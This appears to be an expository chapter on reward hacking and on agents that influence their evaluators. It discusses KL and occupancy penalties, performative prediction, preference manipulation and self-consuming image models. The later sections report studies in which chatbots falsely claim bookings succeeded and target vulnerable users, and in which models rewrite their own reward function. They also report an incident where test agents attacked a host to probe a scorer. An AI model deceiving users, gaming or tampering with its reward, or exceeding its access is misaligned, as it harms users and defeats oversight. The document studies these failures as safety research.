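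A total budget has a different weakness: it also counts harmless differences. In the shop that corrects its excess, the agent would eventually use up any fixed budget, even though the shop's stock hardly changes. A language-model agent that diverges by 0.0007 nats per token accumulates 700 nats over a million tokens, perhaps only by writing in a slightly different style. A budget small enough to prevent dangerous drift would also rule out that change in style.

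For plain text generation, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the summed divergence of the actions. This is because the situation is the text written so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. They expected the two to differ once engineers trained language models over long conversations or with tools. If such an agent manages a company's records, many different transcripts can leave the records in the same state. A penalty on the occupancy of those states would depend only on what happened to the records, not on the wording of the transcripts. Someone would also have to decide which features of the world to track.

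### Tests with insulin, traffic and tomatoes

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties on several simulated tasks. They estimated how far two occupancy measures differ by training a separate network, much like the discriminator in a GAN, to distinguish the agent's situations and actions from the base policy's. The agent lost reward for those the network classified as unlike the base policy's.

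In one task, the agent gives insulin to simulated patients with diabetes. The true reward reflects their health, while the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each dose, until the patients' glucose levels are far outside the healthy range. In another task, the agent sets lockdown rules during a pandemic, and the proxy leaves out the political harm the rules cause. In the last task, a robot waters tomatoes in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares. The proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

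The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
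| Proxy, state-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Proxy, state-action occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Every agent trained without a penalty did much worse than its base policy. In glucose control, the action penalties prevented this collapse but did not improve on the base policy. The occupancy chi-squared penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. Most of this gain came from penalizing occupancy instead of actions, since the occupancy KL penalty did nearly as well. In the tomato world, the choice of chi-squared over KL mattered more.

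The results for the other two tasks are less dramatic. In traffic control, penalizing actions already gave most of the available gain. In the pandemic task, even the best penalty in the table achieved only about a tenth of the available gain. Each score is for a penalty at its best strength, which designers could not identify without seeing the true reward. However, occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths.

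These tests support the defenders in one respect, because a suitable restraint let agents improve on the base policy despite a flawed reward. But that restraint is harder to apply than the one in guided image sampling, because it requires knowing which situations the base policy leads to. The researchers could learn this by running their base policies in a simulator. For a task that takes months in the real world, nobody can easily find out which situations people would have reached by following the behavioral prior.

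### Hacks that are as close as improvements

Even a perfect estimate of occupancy helps only if reward hacking leads farther from the base policy than real improvement does. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four gridworlds. For each, they trained a safe policy in a version where cheating was impossible, a hacking policy on the flawed reward, and an ideal policy on the true reward. They then checked whether any weight λ on the penalty for deviating from the safe policy would rank the ideal policy above the other two.

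Let J be a policy's proxy reward and D the divergence of its occupancy measure from the safe policy's. To beat the safe policy, the ideal one needs

λ < (J_ideal − J_safe) / D_ideal

If the hack has a higher proxy reward and lies farther from the safe policy, the ideal policy beats it only when

λ > (J_hack − J_ideal) / (D_hack − D_ideal)

Suppose the safe, ideal and hacking policies have proxy rewards of 10, 20 and 100, and the safe and ideal policies have divergences of 0 and 2. The ideal policy scores higher than the safe one only if the penalty weight λ is below 5. If the hacking policy's divergence is 3, the ideal policy scores higher than it only if λ is above 80, so no weight works. The hacking policy's divergence would have to exceed 18 before any weight could satisfy both conditions.

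Each agent's learned values define two policies. The soft policy chooses higher-valued actions more often, and the greedy policy chooses the highest-valued action except on 5% of moves, which are random. The table gives the share of ten training runs in which at least one weight worked.

| Gridworld | Soft, chi-squared | Soft, KL | Greedy, chi-squared | Greedy, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
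| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut that is penalized only when a supervisor is watching, and some weight often worked. No weight ever worked in Rocks and Diamonds. There, the agent should deliver diamonds, which earn it 1 point per step, and avoid rocks, which lose it 1 point, but it can flip a switch that makes each rock appear to be worth 10. A weight large enough to cancel the false reward from rocks would probably also cancel the gain from delivering more diamonds.

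The test shows a limit of occupancy penalties, but it compares only three fixed policies. Opryshko and colleagues did not train an agent with the penalty, and such an agent might have found a fourth policy that improved on the safe one without hacking. That may partly explain why Laidlaw and colleagues succeeded in their own tomato world, which comes from the same family of gridworlds but has a different base policy and setup.

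Opryshko and colleagues also presented a rival method. Before the agent learns from a new experience, the method forecasts how the agent would behave after training with it and without it, then rejects the experience if including it would lower the reward that the agent currently expects. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the true reward in all four gridworlds and three robot tasks, but they needed initial data without any hacks. In Tomato Watering, where putting on a bucket makes every tomato look watered, the method worked only when the researchers supplied a model of the world that stayed accurate with the bucket on.

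## Actions that change the world and its judges

In Tomato Watering, the bucket changes what the robot sees but leaves the tomatoes dry. An image generator has no equivalent action. However strongly guidance pushes a sample toward "goldfinch", the classifier's parameters stay the same, and it would give the same picture the same score again.

An agent acts in the same world as its evaluator, so its actions can affect how it is later scored. Suppose an agent recommends news articles and earns a point for every click. It can drive away readers whose clicks are hard to win, change what the remaining readers like or believe, and, if it has access to the click records, add clicks that nobody made. The reward models discussed earlier also made mistakes, but they gave a text the same score regardless of what the agent had done before.

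### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such a forecast performative because it influences the outcome it predicts. The paper evaluates a model by its performative risk, its average loss on the data that result from using it. If engineers keep retraining on the latest data, they may reach a stable point, where the model has the lowest average loss on the data it produces. But another model that affects the data differently may have a lower performative risk.

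Their example of a biased coin shows the difference, and it works equally well as a story about loans. Let θ be the amount by which the bank's forecast of default exceeds 50% for the riskier half of its borrowers and falls short of 50% for the safer half. The forecast sets the interest rate, so suppose the actual risk in the riskier half is

0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2·θ

and the risk in the safer half is below 50% by the same margin. If the bank measures its loss by squared error, the performative risk is

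0.25 − 0.4·θ + 0.6·θ²

| Model | Forecast for riskier half | Actual default rate | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Lowest performative risk | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

Repeated retraining raises the forecast from 70% to 74%, then to 74.8%, approaching 75%, where forecast and outcome agree. The model with the lowest loss overstates the risk by almost seven percentage points. Overstating the risk pushes the two halves further apart and makes defaults easier to predict, which lowers the loss by more than the forecast error raises it. None of these losses includes the harm to people who default because of their interest rate.

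*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against treating the phenomenon as merely Goodhart's law under a new name. In the loan example, the bank's loss measures forecast error correctly throughout, but the bank can reduce that loss by changing the borrowers.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. Under similar conditions, every stable point is close to the best model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example with stronger feedback in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

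Defenders of the analogy want engineers to retrain the evaluator as the planner produces new kinds of plans. The retrained evaluator may then be accurate about a world the agent has made worse, and engineers would not be able to detect this from the evaluator's own records. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) states that nobody can refute a stable predictor's optimality using the data it induces.

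### Incentives that training can hide

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study auto-induced distributional shift, in which a learner changes the distribution of its own inputs. They do not regard this shift as always bad. A system that warns drivers of collisions ought to make collisions rarer, even though its predictions then fail to come true. The shift becomes a problem when a learner improves its score by making a change its designers did not want.

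Whether a learner finds such a change depends on how it learns. In their simplest test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the honest prediction for each is zero. But predicting above 0.5 for one number removes all the variation from the other at the next step. If that variation would have caused an average squared error of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the error now and removes 1 at the next step.

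Ordinary training passed the test because it adjusts each prediction using only the error at that step. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This tended to keep learners that had made their future predictions easier, and it could cause high failure rates even though the loss function was unchanged. Agents meant to maximize only their immediate reward could fail in the same way, and Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, sometimes failed too.

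In a simulated news service built so that recommendations shift users' interests, population-based training made those interests drift earlier, faster and further. A company could unintentionally set up a similar selection process by training each version of a recommender on single clicks, which seems safe because it ignores long-term effects, and then keeping the version with the best figures for the month.

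As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that it could not benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Whose preferences count

When an agent changes what people want, even a perfect measurement of their preferences doesn't settle which preferences the agent should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, to whom an AI system can either show conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them at first and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each further one at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, showing him one at every step has the same total score as doing nothing after two steps and a higher total after three.

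Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. Each counts a different version of the person as the judge.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Favors converting Bob if there is time to benefit |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Favors converting Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
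| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up any improvement on that development |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves the AI little it may do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no regard for later | Can favor clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer selects | Requires a moral choice by the designer |
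| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

When everything is judged by a person's initial wishes, the agent gains nothing by making those wishes easier to satisfy. But if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the designers learn his preferences, the agent does best by keeping him that way, and by converting him back if he ever changes his mind. This objective can also make a person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

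The mathematics gives no reason to protect Bob by declaring his later preferences invalid. Suppose the system plays Bob a kind of music that he dislikes at first and then loves. The rewards could be the same, yet many people would welcome this influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a problem may not identify the right objective. Asking what Bob endorses on reflection is only a partial solution, since the converted Bob may reflect and approve of his new beliefs.

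They assume that the designers know the preferences of every version of a person and how the agent affects those preferences, so better data would not remove the difficulty. They are still cautiously optimistic, because parents, teachers and friends change people's wishes all the time, mostly in acceptable ways, without a theory of which self should decide.

### Manipulation learned from simulated users

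Companies have reasons to train chatbots on users' ratings, which are free to collect and reflect what keeps customers satisfied. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model might learn from such ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. After every round, the researchers retrained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

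In the four groups of conversations, users sought support for harmful urges, asked for help with a booking, wanted advice on whether to try something harmful, or raised political questions. Some users gave good ratings for bad reasons. For example, a person with a drug habit might rate a chatbot highly for encouraging it.

The starting model behaved well in nearly all these conversations, except some about trying something harmful, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. When a booking failed, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, since users could not see the error, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. When users were unsure about a harmful act, it left out the dangers, and more users went ahead with it. Larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

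The researchers then made only a small share of the users in the therapy-like conversations vulnerable. Even when that share was 2%, the chatbot learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else proper advice. This model scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

Targeting of this kind is also cheap in KL divergence. Suppose a base policy encourages a drug habit in one reply out of 10,000, and the trained model always does so, but only with 2% of users. Averaged over all conversations, the divergence is

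0.02·log 10,000 ≈ 0.18 nats

The obvious remedies helped only partly. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy-like conversations, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better, but not reliably. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

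When the researchers let a trained chatbot reason in private before replying, it nearly always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good. They caution that such reasoning may not show how the model reaches its answers.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues admit that some of the feedback is unrealistic, especially when a user tries something harmful, enjoys it and then rates the chatbot more highly. They answer that a small minority of such users would be enough, and they cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on ratings taught models to mislead real human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Simulated users may also be more realistic than they seem. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a paper on misalignment among models that compete for audiences, cites work in which language models reproduced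 aspects of human thinking. Still, simulated feedback is good evidence of what behavior training can produce, but much weaker evidence of how often that behavior would occur with a real product.

### From preference data to the scorer itself

An agent's answers also become training data for its evaluator, a reward model that learns from people's comparisons of those answers. The comparisons record which answer people preferred but not why.

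In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) exploited this gap. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available language model, so that its good answers to certain requests tended to mention "AI" and its poor answers did not. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. It did not favor the word itself, since it chose the answer without "AI" 79.4% of the time when the content was similar.

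Yet in 41% of the resulting comparisons, the chosen answer contained the word and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse occurred in about 0.1%. A survey of human judges showed a similar pattern. The reward model trained on these comparisons scored the answer containing the word higher in 76.9% of otherwise similar pairs. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then raised the share of answers containing it from 19% to 100%. The penalty was a small obstacle because going from a fifth of answers to all of them requires a KL divergence of only about log 5, or 1.6 nats.

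In further tests, best-of-n sampling amplified nine other planted biases, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and a wish for self-preservation. It did not amplify bias when biased and unbiased answers were equally good. The researchers deliberately linked quality to bias, so the study shows that the procedure would reward tampering but does not show that models tamper on their own. Existing remedies either failed or made the answers worse.

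More directly, a model can change the program that computes its reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in a new task, although nobody had trained them to. This happened less than 1% of the time, but neither retraining the models to stop cheating nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. The review calls the evidence on reward hacking consistent but weak, because ordinary training might never include such a series of tasks.

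In July 2026, outside any such arrangement, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research examined what the agents had written. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the automated scorer worked rather than stealing the answers.

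Many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks. This fits the earlier example, where the trick gained most when honest plans scored badly. METR warns that its investigators had to rely on AI tools to read most of the material and that some of the agents' activity was missing from it. We also can't tell from the incident whether a stronger KL penalty would have prevented the attack. But it does show agents treating the scorer as part of the world they could act on, which no image generator can do during sampling.

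### How far the usual restraints help

Most people don't bribe their examiners or alter their own grades, so a behavioral prior should give such acts a low probability. This is an advantage over an agent with no prior. How well the prior protects against such an act depends on how long the agent can benefit from it.

Suppose the base policy takes a manipulative action one time in 10,000, and the action adds 1 unit of reward at every remaining step. The agent otherwise follows its base policy, and the KL penalty is β = 10. With T steps left, tilting multiplies the odds of manipulation by exp(T/10).

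| Steps left to benefit | Chance that the agent manipulates |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03% |
| 50 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 200 | over 99.99% |

The agent incurs the KL penalty for manipulation once but benefits at every later step. A prior therefore discourages manipulation that brings a single gain much more effectively than manipulation that brings gains for months. Milder influence is also common among people. A model of human behavior includes salespeople, flatterers and campaigners, and every sentence in a manipulative conversation may be one that an ordinary person would write.

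Another proposal is to fix the evaluator in advance, so that it is as unalterable as an image classifier and an agent gains nothing by making its judges easier to please. But a fixed evaluator applies the preferences people had when engineers built it, which risks the lock-in that Bob's case illustrates. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a user's early approval of unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would keep encouraging those ways of thinking even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

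An evaluator can also be misled without being changed. For example, one that receives only the conversation cannot detect that a booking failed. Hahm and colleagues found a related weakness when they replaced their reward model with others that the biased model had never influenced. These reward models did not favor the planted bias, but choosing the best answer from a larger set still amplified it, because the better answers contained it.

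Engineers face a trade-off that image guidance mostly avoids. They can freeze the evaluator, which leaves its mistakes for the agent to exploit, or retrain it, in which case it learns from people and data that the agent has already affected. Data from people who have not dealt with the agent would ease the problem, but such people may be hard to find once many people use the agent.

Short episodes also weaken the incentive, as the table suggests, because converting Bob is not worthwhile within two steps. But some forms of influence work immediately. Clickbait gets a click right away but reduces the reader's trust later, so an agent that looks only one step ahead favors it, while one that looks further may not. Carroll and colleagues mention that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The harmful behavior that Williams and colleagues found also arose in conversations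 of one or two turns. Training on up to ten turns did not produce much more of it, but they attribute this to unstable training, not to longer conversations being safer.

An agent with a short horizon ignores everything beyond the next few steps, so it can't plan a month's work. Tests by Krueger and colleagues also show that a selection process outside the episode can bring the long-term incentive back.

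### Pictures that become training data

Image generation has its own feedback loop, which runs from one model to the next. Midjourney, a popular image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and the user can ask for a larger version of a favorite. The JourneyDB dataset collects these favorites, which later models can learn from. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyze the long-term effects of this loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

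In their model, users choose among the pictures with odds proportional to exp(r(x)), where r(x) measures how much they like picture x. If users choose from a very large number of pictures and the next generator learns only from their choices, its distribution is

next(x) ∝ current(x)·exp(r(x))

After t rounds, the exponent is t·r(x), so the result is again the tilted distribution, with β = 1/t, although nobody trained a generator on a reward. In terms of image guidance, each round raises the guidance weight by 1.

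Choosing from only four pictures slows the change, because no picture can become more than four times as likely in one round, much as with a quantilizer at q = 1/4. But these factors multiply, so over ten rounds a picture can become up to about a million times as likely.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that if each generator learns only from the pictures users choose, eventually all the pictures have the highest possible reward. Adding real photographs in every round limits the KL divergence from the original distribution while still raising the average reward. In tests on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, they used a classifier's confidence in place of users' choices, and retraining amplified the classifier's biases.

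Pictures can also lose variety when nobody selects them. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), diffusion models trained only on earlier models' pictures quickly lost quality and diversity, and in later rounds mostly copied their training images. Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. *ForTIFAI* (2025) cites a finding that as little as 1% generated data can cause such a collapse, but also a critique that many experiments use unrealistic conditions, such as training on generated data alone.

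Fresh real data helps in most accounts. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) describes one study in which only new real data prevented the decline, and another in which keeping the share of generated data low enough was sufficient. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) adds that keeping earlier generated data and combining it with new real data can also stabilize a model.

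Engineers have more time to intervene in this loop than in an agent's influence on its users. A picture affects later generators only after someone publishes or selects it and a company trains a new model, and the company can filter the data before training. *Dream machine* (2026) describes the evidence of collapse in recently released models as mixed and notes that most companies have not disclosed how much generated material they remove. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the apparent stability comes from filtering.
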